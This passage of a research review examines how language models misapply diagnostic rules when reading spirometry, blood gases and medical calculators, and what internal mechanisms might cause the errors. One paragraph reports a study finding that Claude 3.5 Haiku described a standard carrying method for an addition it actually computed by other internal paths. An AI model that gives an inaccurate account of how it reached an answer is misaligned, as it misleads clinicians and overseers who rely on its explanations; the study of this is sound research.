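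Specialists also disagree with one another. In Izmir, all three gave the same reading for 82% of a subset of 50 tests before discussing them. In *Application of Artificial Intelligence in the Interpretation of Pulmonary Function Tests* (Saad, Pandey and colleagues, 2025), eight senior lung specialists matched the reference answer in 65.8% of 3,520 readings, and individual specialists ranged from 54% to 79%. Their task was harder because the categories included grades of severity, so these results don't show that GPT-5.2 performs as well as a specialist. But a score of 72% against human readings shouldn't be judged as if specialists would score 100%.

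### GPT-5.5 and the 26 obstructive tests

*Accuracy and reproducibility of a large language model in assessing spirometry* (Al-Otaibi, Alahmadi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, on 150 reports from two hospitals in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia. The model also received written definitions of each pattern and the relevant chapters of a standard textbook, *Ruppel's Manual of Pulmonary Function Testing*. The study didn't test the model without these materials, so it can't show whether they made a difference.

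GPT-5.5 could choose from six answers, including "nonspecific" and "uninterpretable". It agreed with the clinicians on 92 tests, or 61%. Its Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.47. In Izmir, GPT-5.2's kappa was 0.58 before the guidance and 0.61 after, and Gemini's was 0.55 both times.

| Label | Clinicians | GPT-5.5 | Both, for the same test |
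|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 72 | 57 | 52 |
| Obstructive | 26 | 10 | 7 |
| Restrictive | 32 | 42 | 23 |
| Mixed | 1 | 18 | 0 |
| Nonspecific | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Uninterpretable | 17 | 23 | 10 |

The GPT-5.5 figures in the middle column are calculated from the published predictive values, which give the share of each label that was correct. GPT-5.5 correctly labelled 7 of the 26 obstructive tests. It also labelled 18 tests "mixed", a category that includes obstruction, but the clinicians had found only one mixed test, and it was not among the 18. Many of the 18 could be among the 19 obstructive tests that GPT-5.5 did not label obstructive, so it recognised obstruction in somewhere between 7 and 25 of the 26 tests.

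The instructions made this kind of disagreement likely because their categories overlapped. They defined obstruction as a ratio below the LLN, and a mixed pattern as a low ratio with a low FVC, so a test with both low values met both definitions. A low FVC with a normal ratio could be called either "restrictive" or "nonspecific", since spirometry alone can't separate the two. Part of the disagreement may therefore be about which of two permitted names to use.

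It is also unclear whether GPT-5.5 had the limits it was supposed to apply. Al-Otaibi and colleagues report that the model extracted measured values, predicted values and the percentages calculated from them, but they list no LLNs or z-scores. If the reports didn't include them either, GPT-5.5 would have had to recall the right reference equation and calculate the limit to follow its instructions. One of the two hospitals used GLI's equations, and the other used an older set from the European Community for Coal and Steel.

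This makes the Jeddah study weaker evidence on the central question, because a model that falls back on percent predicted when it has no LLN is not ignoring the rule as Llama did. The reference standard was also weaker, because only one member of the hospital team interpreted each test during routine care. Al-Otaibi and colleagues acknowledge that this person may have known things about the patient that were not in the report.

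In the same study, GPT-5.5 did much better at judging whether a bronchodilator had produced a significant response, which the standard defines as a rise in FEV1 or FVC of more than 10% of the predicted value. It agreed with the clinicians in 97% of 117 tests, finding 10 of the 13 responses and reporting none that the clinicians hadn't. Always answering "no response" would have scored 89%, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was still 0.86. GPT-5.5 could evidently calculate a change and compare it with a threshold when the question was that narrow.

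### The same report, a different answer

Al-Otaibi and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 on every report three times with the same prompt. The first and second answers matched on 66.0% of the tests, the second and third on 79.3%, and the first and third on 61.3%. The model's answers matched each other about as often as they matched the clinicians' answers.

This result is valuable because it doesn't depend on the reference standard. The numbers on a report don't change between readings, so when two answers differ, either at least one is wrong or the definitions allow both. Overlapping definitions probably account for some of the changes, but even in those cases GPT-5.5 wasn't applying a fixed rule for choosing between the labels.

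The same instability complicates the Izmir results. Özkan and colleagues ran each model once with the basic prompt and once with the guidance, using the ordinary web versions, which don't let the user control how much answers vary. If GPT-5.2 behaves like GPT-5.5, many of its answers would have changed on a second reading even without the guidance. The seven extra tests it got right could easily be due to chance, and so could the drop from 86 to 82 in the recount. Gemini's move towards "mixed" is harder to attribute to chance, because random changes tend to cancel out, and Gemini gave 17 more "mixed" answers and 15 fewer "obstructive" ones on the same 110 tests.

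### Reading tests that nobody should read

In Izmir the models also did badly at the quality check that comes before the ratio. The specialists accepted 378 of the 500 tests (75.6%), even though the study had included only tests graded A to C for quality. GPT-5.2 accepted 92.8% before the guidance and 91.0% after it. Gemini accepted 94.4% both times.

The totals imply that, before the guidance, GPT-5.2 accepted at least 86 of the 122 tests that the specialists rejected as unfit for interpretation, and Gemini accepted at least 94. The models would then have named a pattern for most of these tests. If the person stopped blowing too soon, for example, a model could miss the obstruction even if it correctly compared the ratio with its LLN.

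Using images may matter more for judging quality than it did for classifying patterns. Özkan and colleagues found that the models extracted the numbers perfectly, but judging quality also means looking at a curve for a hesitant start, a cough or an early finish. The extraction test doesn't show that the models could do this.

GPT-5.5 was less permissive. It accepted 127 of the 150 tests in Jeddah, while the respiratory therapist who graded them accepted 132. The two disagreed on 19 tests. GPT-5.5 accepted 7 of the 18 tests that the therapist rejected, and rejected 12 that the therapist accepted.

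GPT-5.5 also failed to follow its instructions. It had to judge the start of the blow, its length and its end, and reject any test that failed one of these criteria. The published figures imply that it found 3 faulty starts, 8 blows that were too short and 9 faulty endings. At most 20 tests could therefore have failed, yet it rejected 23. At least three of the rejected tests had passed every criterion by GPT-5.5's own account, and the true number is probably higher because a blow that is too short is likely to have a faulty ending too. The number is small, but disagreement among doctors can't explain it. The therapist was not perfectly consistent either, and marked 19 tests as faulty at the end but rejected only 18 overall.

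Clinicians are often lenient about the quality of spirometry tests. Al-Otaibi and colleagues cite a 2020 study by van de Hei and colleagues in which clinicians accepted a large share of tests although few met the formal criteria. They also cite a study by Cengiz and colleagues (2025) in which only 62.5% of 1,000 tests carried out by experienced staff were acceptable. Sunjaya (2025) warns that poor technical quality is a particular problem for software that reads tests from primary care. The hospital tests from Izmir and Jeddah may therefore be easier to read than those a model would receive from a family doctor.

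Test quality also explains most of the apparent gap between the two studies. Özkan and colleagues calculated accuracy only for the 362 tests that everyone accepted, and they acknowledge that this probably overstates the models' accuracy. If we count all 500 tests and treat naming a pattern for a test the specialists rejected as an error, GPT-5.2's accuracy before the guidance falls from 72% to between 56% and 63%, and Gemini's from 70% to between 53% and 59%. The 61% for GPT-5.5 already includes the unusable tests. If we leave out every test that either GPT-5.5 or the clinicians rejected, its score rises to 82 out of 120, or 68%. The three models therefore did about equally well when scored on comparable terms.

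### Smaller studies, and newer models

Al-Otaibi and colleagues summarise four smaller studies, which are consistent with this picture but add little precision. Park and colleagues (2024) compared Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all long since superseded, on data from a portable spirometer. Accuracy varied with the model and the prompt, and was highest when the prompt included a few worked examples. In the Izmir study, by contrast, 200 examples and written guidance barely helped. But the tasks differed, since Park and colleagues asked the models to diagnose lung disease from numerical data.

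Rohita and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT 100 adult reports. It was good at telling normal tests from abnormal ones, and most of its clearer disagreements with the physicians involved obstructive and mixed patterns. Özkaya and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on 100 children's reports and found moderate agreement with lung specialists, with weaker results for technical quality and for restrictive and mixed patterns. Abbas and colleagues (2026) used only 10 sets of results, all from complete lung function tests, which include more measurements than spirometry. ChatGPT agreed fully with the specialists on four of them.

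The mixed pattern causes trouble in nearly all of these studies. In their review of the field, *Large language models in respiratory care*, Porcella, Fabozzi and colleagues (2026) also describe general-purpose models as only moderately reliable at reading lung function tests and inconsistent on borderline or mixed patterns. They report that models tied to guidelines or trained on the curves did better, at least when given complete and structured data. If "tied to guidelines" only means putting the guideline in the prompt, the two October studies suggest that this finding is optimistic. Clinicians' own labels also seem to depart furthest from the written definitions on mixed patterns, so some of the inconsistency that Porcella and colleagues attribute to the models may come from those labels.

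No published study appears to have tested how well the strongest models now available, OpenAI's GPT-6 series, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 series and Google's Gemini 4, read spirometry. The newest model with results is GPT-5.5, which did no better than GPT-5.2. However, the two were tested on different reports with different instructions, and GPT-5.5 may not have been given the LLNs, so the comparison is a poor guide to how its successors would do.

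## Do models fail in the same way on other diagnostic rules?

Doctors also diagnose the cause of acute abdominal pain in steps. They examine the patient, order blood tests, compare each result with its normal range and, if necessary, choose a scan. In *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models could do this using the records of 2,400 patients from a Boston hospital. Each patient had appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the wall of the bowel).

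Each model started with only the history of the illness. It had to request the physical examination, blood tests and scans, and name a diagnosis when it was ready. Hager and colleagues tested Llama 2 Chat, a predecessor of the Llama model that misread the breathing test, and two models built on Llama 2, OASST and WizardLM. They could not test commercial models such as GPT-4 because of the rules for using the patient data.

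| | Llama 2 Chat | OASST | WizardLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 45.5% | 54.9% | 53.9% |
| Requested the physical examination first | 97.1% | 79.8% | 53.1% |
| Recognised a low blood result as low | 26.5% | 70.2% | 45.8% |
| Recognised a high blood result as high | 50.1% | 77.2% | 24.1% |

The guidelines for all four diseases recommend a physical examination, preferably before anything else. Llama 2 Chat followed that advice most reliably but made the worst diagnoses. The models also left out blood tests. OASST, for example, requested pancreatic enzymes for only 56.5% of the patients with pancreatitis.

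The two bottom rows come from a separate test, which closely resembles comparing a ratio with its LLN. The models received each blood result with its reference range and only had to say whether it was below, within or above the range. Hager and colleagues point out that anyone who can read numbers should get all of these right.

In another experiment, Hager and colleagues gave the models all the information at once and changed only the order of the examination, blood tests and scans. Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis varied by up to 18.0 percentage points, and the largest swings for OASST and WizardLM were 7.9 and 5.4 points. Someone applying a rule with fixed priorities would reach the same diagnosis regardless of the order in which the results were presented.

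### Newer models, same patients

These models are now long out of date. In *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*, Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with eight newer models. On half of the patients, the share of correct diagnoses ranged from 61.6% for OpenAI's o3-mini to 78.0% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. They labelled 71.9% to 85.4% of blood results correctly as high, normal or low.

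That is probably a large improvement on Llama 2, but the remaining errors are hard to interpret because the published prompts ask for these labels without mentioning any reference ranges. If the models were not given the ranges, they had to recall them, as GPT-5.5 may have had to recall the limits in the Jeddah spirometry study.

The models that labelled blood results more accurately were not consistently better at diagnosis. GPT-4.1 was the best of the eight at labelling but ranked sixth at diagnosis, where it got slightly fewer patients right than DeepSeek-R1, the worst at labelling. This may be partly because a model could often get the diagnosis from the scan report without using the blood tests. In Hager and colleagues' data, 82.7% of the radiologists' reports on patients with appendicitis stated that the appendix was dilated, enlarged or full of fluid.

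By March 2026, a system built on newer models had caught up with the doctors. *Emulating Clinician Cognition via Self-Evolving Deep Clinical Research* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes DxEvolve, which runs on models such as DeepSeek-V3.2, requests tests step by step and looks up notes it wrote on earlier patients. On 80 patients whose records four doctors had read for the 2024 study, its accuracy was 90.4%, compared with 88.8% for the doctors. Its requests also matched the patients' real work-ups more closely than the same models' requests did in Hager and colleagues' original set-up. The scores were 0.89 and 0.68 respectively, on a scale from 0 to 1 that partly reflects the order of the steps.

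In the comparison with the doctors, each side had an advantage. The doctors saw the whole record at once, while DxEvolve had to request it. But DxEvolve had notes from the other 2,320 patients in the dataset, all from the same hospital and all with one of the same four diseases. A model without such notes has to choose among all causes of abdominal pain, which leads to many errors. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) reports 111 misdiagnoses from single runs on 599 similar patients. In 74% of them, the wrong answer was an acute abdominal condition outside the four.

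Notes that cover only four diseases would help a model avoid that kind of error. The notes raised accuracy by 9.1% on the Boston patients but by only 5% on patients with three of the same diseases at the Chinese PLA General Hospital.

### Four ways to get a rule wrong

A final diagnosis can't show why a model failed. If a model called patient A obstructed, at least four different errors could be responsible:

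- **Rule not known.** The model has no correct version of the rule, for example because it has never linked obstruction to the ratio.
- **Rule known but not applied.** It can state the rule when asked, but diagnoses from the low FEV1 without checking the ratio.
- **Wrong comparison.** It checks the ratio, but against the wrong limit, or it misjudges which number is larger.
- **Wrong order.** It makes every comparison correctly, but lets the FEV1 settle the question before the ratio.

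Bedi and colleagues recorded what each model requested and when, so readers can tell a skipped step from one taken out of order. The table gives results for seven of the models on the other half of the patients, with each model handling the whole case alone.

| Model | Examination requested first | Examination requested at any point | Correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.2% | 74.4% | 70.6% |
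| GPT-4.1 | 63.7% | 64.0% | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.3% | 64.7% | 74.0% |
| GPT-4o | 49.9% | 50.1% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 49.8% | 58.2% | 75.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.6% | 77.9% | 74.0% |
| o3-mini | 1.9% | 1.9% | 63.5% |

GPT-4o requested the examination first for half of the patients and never requested it for the other half, so its problem was omission. Llama 3.3 requested it more often than any other model here, but usually after something else, which is an error of order.

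o3-mini requested almost nothing and diagnosed from the history. Yet when Bedi and colleagues divided the work among three copies of o3-mini, one of which only had to gather information, that copy requested an examination for 80.8% of patients and did so first for 59.4%. The share of correct diagnoses rose from 63.5% to 77.0%. The model could evidently carry out the step, and the larger task had not led it to do so.

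However, the order made little difference to the diagnosis. Llama 3.3 rarely started with the examination but did as well as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Abdominal pain is a limited test case for this reason. Starting with the examination is good practice and can spare the patient unnecessary scans, but a scan that shows an inflamed appendix means much the same whenever the doctor orders it. In spirometry, the meaning of a low FVC depends on the FEV1/FVC ratio.

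### Recognising advice and giving it

In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the gap between knowing a rule and applying it. They collected 3,418 guidelines published since 2015 and used GPT-4o to extract 32,155 recommendations from them. For each recommendation, DeepSeek-R1 wrote a conversation in which a clinician gives a patient that advice.

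To measure detection, Tan and colleagues showed a model the whole conversation and asked it to identify any clinical recommendation. To measure adherence, they cut the conversation off just before the clinician gave the advice, and the model had to write the next reply without further instructions. In both tests, GPT-4o judged whether the answer contained the recommendation.

The eight models, all released between April 2024 and August 2025, detected 71.1% to 89.6% of the recommendations but followed 21.8% to 63.2%. GPT-5 followed the most. Tan and colleagues also looked at 6,632 recommendations where a mistake could cause death or severe harm within hours or days. Every model detected a larger share of these than of the full set but followed a smaller share.

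Tan and colleagues call this a "know-do" gap, but their detection test doesn't establish that a model knows a guideline, because the text it is given already contains the advice. Llama 3 8B, a small model, detected 79.4% of the recommendations and GPT-5 detected 79.5%, although their adherence was 21.8% and 63.2%. We would expect such similar detection scores if the test mostly measures reading comprehension. When the models also had to name the guideline, whose title the conversation usually didn't reveal, the best score was 29.7%. That score doesn't show how much the models know either, because naming a document is harder than knowing what it recommends. In some cases, the models may have failed to give the advice because they didn't know it.

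The adherence test is also strict. The model gets one reply, which the judge marks as a success or a failure, though a careful clinician might reasonably have used that reply to ask another question. Human annotators who checked a sample of replies could also give a middle score, and they gave it to about 44% of them. They found the recommendation completely missing in fewer than one in five.

GPT-4o was sometimes too lenient. It accepted a general remark about immunotherapy as following a recommendation for the drug tebentafusp. The adherence rates are a reason to worry that patients may not hear specific advice when they need it, but they are weak evidence about which of the four errors is responsible.

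### Rules with a formula

Medical calculators offer a better test of whether a model has learned a rule, because each has a written formula or scoring table. MedCalc-Bench, a widely used set of problems, covers 55 calculators, such as estimates of kidney function and scores for the risk of heart disease. The model reads a patient's notes, chooses the formula, extracts the values and does the arithmetic. An error at one step can cause errors in later steps.

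*From Scores to Steps* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to check each step of the answers to 940 of these problems. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% when only the final answer counted to 43.6% when every step had to be right. Part of the drop comes from a stricter rounding rule. The original benchmark accepts answers to equations within 5%, while Wang and colleagues allowed an error of only 0.005 in an answer with two decimal places.

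They also counted the errors of Llama 3.1-8B, the model that misread the breathing test. When it worked from memory, it used a wrong or distorted formula 757 times, by far its most common error. A search tool that supplied the formula cut these errors to 211. The tool reduced misjudgments of a finding's clinical meaning much less, from 305 to 238.

Supplying the rule also helped a larger model. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) added the written specification of each calculator to the prompt of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model. The model's accuracy on 1,100 problems rose from 51.9% to 81.5%. Further instructions on how to work through the steps raised it only to 82.0%.

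Krohn-Grimberghe then gave GPT-5.2 the 198 problems that GLM-4.6V still got wrong, with search, other tools and its highest reasoning setting. GPT-5.2 solved 140 of them. Assuming it would also solve every problem that GLM-4.6V had solved, Krohn-Grimberghe estimates that it would score between 94.7% and 97.4% on the whole set. This assumption is plausible but generous, because GPT-5.2 wasn't tested on those problems and might get some of them wrong.

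An October 2026 experiment tests more directly whether a model knows the rule. In *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 write each calculator as a small program, then ran the programs on values known to be correct. Wrong answers therefore couldn't come from the model misreading a note or making an arithmetic mistake.

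The programs that GPT-5.5 wrote from memory gave the right answer to 74.5% of the problems. When GPT-5.5 had the published rules and could repair each program against eight solved examples, the figure rose to 94.9%. Some of the original failures may have been due to rounding or answer format, which the solved examples would have revealed. But a recent model still seems to have an incomplete or incorrect version of many published rules when it can't look them up.

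In the Izmir spirometry study, by contrast, written guidance barely helped. If the models had mainly lacked knowledge of the rule, supplying it should have helped much more. The specialists also seem to have departed from the rule, which may have hidden some of the benefit, but ignorance of the rule still looks like a poor explanation for the models' errors.

With the calculators, models also make an error outside the list of four, in which they put the wrong value into the right rule. Zhong and colleagues' complete system used a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to extract the values, and 80 of the system's 146 wrong answers came from that step. One patient had diabetes, high blood pressure and a prescription for atorvastatin, which lowers cholesterol. Qwen3-8B did not infer high cholesterol from the prescription, so the program counted two risk factors instead of three and gave a heart score of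 4 instead of 5.

The other 66 wrong answers came from the programs. One program looked for "cortisone" in the name of a drug before it looked for "hydrocortisone", found it inside the longer word and converted the dose of the wrong steroid. The benchmark had similar faults. Krohn-Grimberghe found more than 20 errors in its official calculators, including a misspelt variable that removed the points for liver disease from every patient who had it. A program follows its steps in the same order every time, so it also repeats any mistake in them.

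### When a normal value isn't normal

The rule for reading an arterial blood gas is much closer in structure to the spirometry rule. The test measures the blood's acidity, carbon dioxide and bicarbonate. According to the review *Blood gas analysis*, the reader first checks whether the pH is below 7.35 (too acidic) or above 7.45 (too alkaline), and then whether the cause is respiratory, which shows in the carbon dioxide, or metabolic, which shows in the bicarbonate.

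The body partly compensates for either problem, so the reader next calculates the expected compensation and compares it with the measured value. A mismatch suggests a second disorder. In metabolic acidosis, the reader also calculates the anion gap, which is sodium minus the sum of chloride and bicarbonate, to narrow down the cause.

Written versions of the rule are not always reliable. The review wrongly states that carbon dioxide moves in the same direction as pH when the cause is respiratory. It moves in the opposite direction.

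Suppose a patient has metabolic acidosis and a bicarbonate of 14 mmol/L. The expected carbon dioxide pressure is 1.5 × 14 + 8, or 29 mmHg, give or take 2. A measured value of 36 is within the normal range of 35 to 45, but it is too high for this patient, who therefore also has respiratory acidosis. A model that compares each number only with its printed range will miss the second disorder.

*Human-in-the-Loop Performance of LLM-Assisted Arterial Blood Gas Interpretation* (Ayala-De la Cruz, Arenas-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) tested this rule on 200 blood gases from a Mexican hospital. Three medical students each used prepared prompts to lead one chatbot through the steps. The chatbots were ChatGPT with GPT-4o, Microsoft's Copilot with GPT-4, and Google's Gemini. In one round, the chatbot calculated the expected values and interpreted them. In a later round, it only calculated the values,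 and the student made the comparison. Two pathologists provided the reference standard.

The chatbots identified the main disorder well by themselves, with kappas of 0.88 to 0.95, but kappa was only 0.61 to 0.65 for the main and second disorders together. It rose to 0.81 to 0.91 when the students compared the expected and measured values. The prompts named each calculation but didn't give the formula, so the chatbots must have recalled most of the formulas correctly, and their weak step was the comparison.

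The improvement may have other causes, since the second round took place months later, on the same patients, and the study used two versions of Gemini. The prompts also didn't tell the chatbots that the pathologists allowed a difference of only 2 units. Some doctors allow 5 for most disorders, and by that standard 33 of the 74 mixed disorders would have been simple ones. But the chatbots' interpretations agreed no better under the wider limit, and ChatGPT's kappa fell from 0.65 to 0.51, so a different choice of limit doesn't explain their errors.

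The closest parallel to Llama's misreading appeared in pilot tests. When a patient had low albumin (a blood protein), the chatbots attributed this to chronic liver disease and suggested respiratory alkalosis, even when the other values didn't support it. They still used the albumin value properly when correcting the anion gap. Ayala-De la Cruz and colleagues excluded patients with low albumin from the main experiment to avoid this bias, which made the test easier and meant that nobody counted how often the error occurred.

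### Which studies can tell the errors apart?

A study can tell the four errors apart only if it changes one step or records each step separately. The table gives the clearest evidence for each error.

| Kind of error | How a study can isolate it | Clearest result |
|---|---|---|
| Rule not known | Supply the rule and see whether accuracy rises | GPT-5.5's programs went from 74.5% to 94.9% correct, with repairs |
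| Rule known but not applied | Give the same model the step as a separate task | o3-mini went from requesting an examination for 1.9% of patients to 80.8% |
| Wrong comparison | Let a person make the comparison instead | Kappa for blood gases rose from 0.61–0.65 to 0.81–0.91 |
| Wrong order | Record the sequence of the model's actions | Llama 3.3 requested an examination for 77.9% of patients, but first for only 16.6% |

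The evidence that models don't know some rules is stronger than the evidence that they know other rules but don't apply them. The o3-mini result concerns one model that is no longer current, and the albumin error hasn't been quantified. Tan and colleagues' benchmark covers far more of medicine than the other studies, but it can't distinguish these two errors because it doesn't test whether models can state a recommendation from memory.

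The blood gas study can't detect errors in the order of steps because the students' prompts set that order. A model that did well on the main disorder with those prompts might still start with the wrong number when given the whole report at once, as the models did in Izmir.

Llama 3.1 made a wrong comparison when it misread the breathing test, and it may also not have known the rule. Not knowing the rule would fit its many formula errors on the calculators, but Mei and colleagues didn't ask it to state the rule.

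Models do best when they are given the rule and a program does the calculation, or when the question is narrow, such as the response to a bronchodilator or the main disorder in a blood gas. The chatbots did worse at finding a second disorder, where the correct limit depends on an earlier step instead of the normal range printed beside the value.

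## What inside a language model could produce these errors?

Llama 3.1 diagnosed COPD from values below predicted, whereas GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro often answered "restrictive" when specialists saw obstruction. Several mechanisms could produce such errors. They don't all lead to the same answer for Patient A, whose FEV1 and FVC are low but whose FEV1/FVC ratio is normal, so a model's answer for A can help distinguish them.

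A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or short runs of digits. It turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vectors using information from earlier tokens, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. This design has no dedicated place for a rule such as "check the ratio first". To apply the rule, either the layers must have learned it during training, or the model must write out the steps and use them as further input.

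### Associations in the text

Training makes a language model more likely to produce words that tended to follow similar text in its training data. Descriptions of people with COPD often mention smoking, a low FEV1 and values "below predicted", so any of these can make the model more likely to write "COPD". This is roughly what Mei and colleagues mean by shallow association learning.

A simple sum shows how it could go wrong:

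log-odds of COPD = b + w₁(low FEV1) + w₂(low FVC) + w₃(smoker) − w₄(normal ratio)

Each bracket is 1 if the finding is present and 0 if it is absent. Log-odds above 0 mean a probability above 50%. Suppose A smokes, b is −1, and the four weights are 1.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The log-odds are then 0.5, so COPD gets a probability of 62% even though the normal ratio counted against it.

Under the diagnostic rule, a normal ratio rules out obstruction, however many other findings point to COPD. The sum can reproduce this only if w₄ outweighs everything else in it combined, which here means a weight above 2. Training is unlikely to produce such a weight if most people in the training text with a low FEV1 also had a low ratio. Real models can do more than add up findings, but they may not learn to do so when addition usually gives the right answer.

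There is some direct evidence of such shortcuts. In *Efficient Transcoder Adaptation for Fine-Tuned Models*, Tan, Xue and colleagues examined a correct diagnosis of diabetes by Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and found that the answer depended mainly on direct links from the symptoms to the disease. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes a related weakness with numbers. It cites a 2024 study by Mirzadeh and colleagues in which adding irrelevant figures to maths problems lowered the performance of some models by up to 65%. Newer models may be harder to distract, but a spirometry report also contains many values besides the ratio.

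For patient A, this mechanism predicts a false diagnosis of COPD, especially if the report mentions smoking. That fits Llama well but Gemini poorly, since Gemini almost never reported obstruction where the specialists had found none. However, "restriction" is also associated with certain findings, most strongly a low FVC, so the same mechanism could push a model towards "restrictive". That would be the right pattern for A, but not for someone whose ratio was also low.

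### Several rules for the same numbers

A model's training text probably contains at least three cutoffs for spirometry: the fixed ratio of 0.70, the LLN and 80% of predicted. A model could learn all three without learning which measurement each applies to.

The 80% cutoff carries the greatest risk of misdiagnosis for A, whose FEV1 is 74% of predicted. On GOLD's severity scale, that value means moderate COPD. A model would diagnose A with moderate COPD if it had learned the scale but not that the scale applies only after the ratio has shown obstruction.

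Confusing 0.70 with the LLN would change the answers for patients B and C, whose ratios lie between the two cutoffs, but not for patient A, whose ratio of 0.81 is above both.

The instructions for writing SpiroLLM's training reports mixed several rules. Mei and colleagues told DeepSeek to compare the ratio with both its LLN and established thresholds such as 0.70. If the retrieved guidance gave a threshold, DeepSeek was to use it; otherwise, it could default to 0.70. It could also comment on FEV1 percent predicted as a sign of severity. The sample report in the instructions used only 0.70. SpiroLLM compared the ratio with 0.70 in the four full reports in the preprint's appendix, but with the LLN in the case study. A model trained on reports written from such instructions may therefore apply different rules to different patients. However, this evidence comes from fine-tuning on a narrow set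 of reports, so it may be a poor guide to what a general-purpose model learns from a huge mixture of text.

Competing rules explain Llama's misreading less well. Llama counted values as abnormal because they were below 100% of predicted, and none of the three rules uses that cutoff.

### Comparing decimals

*Number Cookbook* (2024) pointed out that models that could solve difficult school maths problems still sometimes stated that 9.11 was larger than 9.9. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* attributes this error to the way numbers are split into tokens. A model often receives 9.11 as "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 as "9", "." and "9". If it compares the last tokens as whole numbers, it will rank 9.11 above 9.9 because 11 is larger than 9.

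This error would usually not affect patient A. The ratio is 0.81 and its lower limit is 0.69, and because both have two decimal places, comparing 81 with 69 gives the right answer. But if the device rounded the ratio to 0.8, the model would compare 8 with 69 and wrongly find the ratio too low.

Splitting numbers into tokens can't explain every error of this kind. The SpiroLLM instructions told DeepSeek not to state that 0.75 was less than 0.70, but comparing the digits after the decimal point, 75 and 70, gives the correct order.

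Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, tested comparisons in which only one number was in scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model trained to follow instructions, chose the larger number 55% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Yet a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal vectors, identified the larger number 95% of the time. The vectors contained the comparison, but the model's answers didn't reliably reflect it. Fine-tuning on the task raised the model's accuracy to 96%.

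The models compared two numbers correctly every time when both were in the same notation. This is a strong argument against poor number comparison as a general explanation for misread spirometry. However, the numbers in scientific notation were all at least 10, which excludes ratios such as 0.81.

Spirometry data can also mix formats. In the patient data that DeepSeek received, the ratio was a fraction, but its limit was in a field called "LLN_percent", which suggests a percentage. A model that compared 0.81 with 69 without converting either would call A obstructed. This is only a possible explanation, and it wouldn't apply to Llama, which never compared the ratio with its limit.

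How close the two numbers are also matters. Yuchi and colleagues used a model's vectors to estimate the size of each number separately. Comparing these estimates was no better than guessing when the numbers differed by less than about 15%. A's ratio is 17% above its limit, but B's and C's are within 5% of theirs. A probe for the result of the comparison generally did better on close pairs, so the models apparently encode more than the rough size of each number.

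An earlier paper, *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024), reports a different kind of representation, in which models encode each digit separately in a circular form, like positions on a clock face with ten hours. This could explain why wrong answers often have one wrong digit instead of being close to the right value. An error in the first digit could turn 0.81 into 0.61, well below the limit for A, while an imprecise estimate of size might turn it into 0.79, which would still be normal. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because a model can represent both the individual digits and the approximate size of the whole number.

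In a 2023 study described in Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, Hanna and colleagues partly worked out how GPT-2 Small, an old model, compares numbers. The model had to complete sentences about something that lasted "from the year 1732 to 17", and particular neurons helped it choose an ending later than 32. The relevant number is obvious in such a sentence, but in a spirometry report a model has to pick out the ratio and its limit from all the other values before it can compare them, and Llama failed at that earlier step.

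### Arithmetic without a fixed procedure

If a report prints the ratio and its LLN, a model has nothing to calculate. If the report gives the volumes but not the ratio, the model has to divide 2.10 by 2.60 for patient A. If the LLN is missing too, the model has to recall a reference equation and use it to calculate the LLN.

Models may do such sums by combining many partial rules instead of following a single method. Nikankin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, call these rules a "bag of heuristics" and argue that together they tend to favour the right number. For example, one neuron in the study promotes answers such as "5", "05" and "005". Nikankin and colleagues classify it under two heuristics that each narrow down the answer without calculating it, one for results between 4 and 6 and one for results that match the digits 005.

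Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. When the model added 36 and 59, one path through it estimated that the total was near 92, and another computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the standard method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

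A model's written explanation may not describe the computation that produced its answer, so the order in which SpiroLLM's reports discuss the measurements doesn't show whether the ratio determined the diagnosis.

*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports that probes could recover the correct result from a model's vectors even when its output was wrong. As in the number comparisons, the error can arise between an internal result and the model's answer. Probes could also predict whether the output would be wrong, with 80% to 90% accuracy in the later layers.

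For patient A, rough arithmetic should be enough. An FEV1 of 2.10 L and an FVC of 2.60 L give a ratio of about 0.8, well above the limit of 0.69. The model would have to make a large error in the ratio or its limit to find obstruction. Patients B and C are easier to misclassify, because an error of only 0.04 in the ratio could move either of them across the LLN.

### Misread images and curves

A model that receives a picture of a report also has to recognise the numbers, and one wrong digit could change the interpretation. If a model read A's FVC as 3.60 L instead of 2.60 L, the ratio calculated from the volumes would be 0.58, which would mean obstruction, although the printed ratio would still be 0.81.

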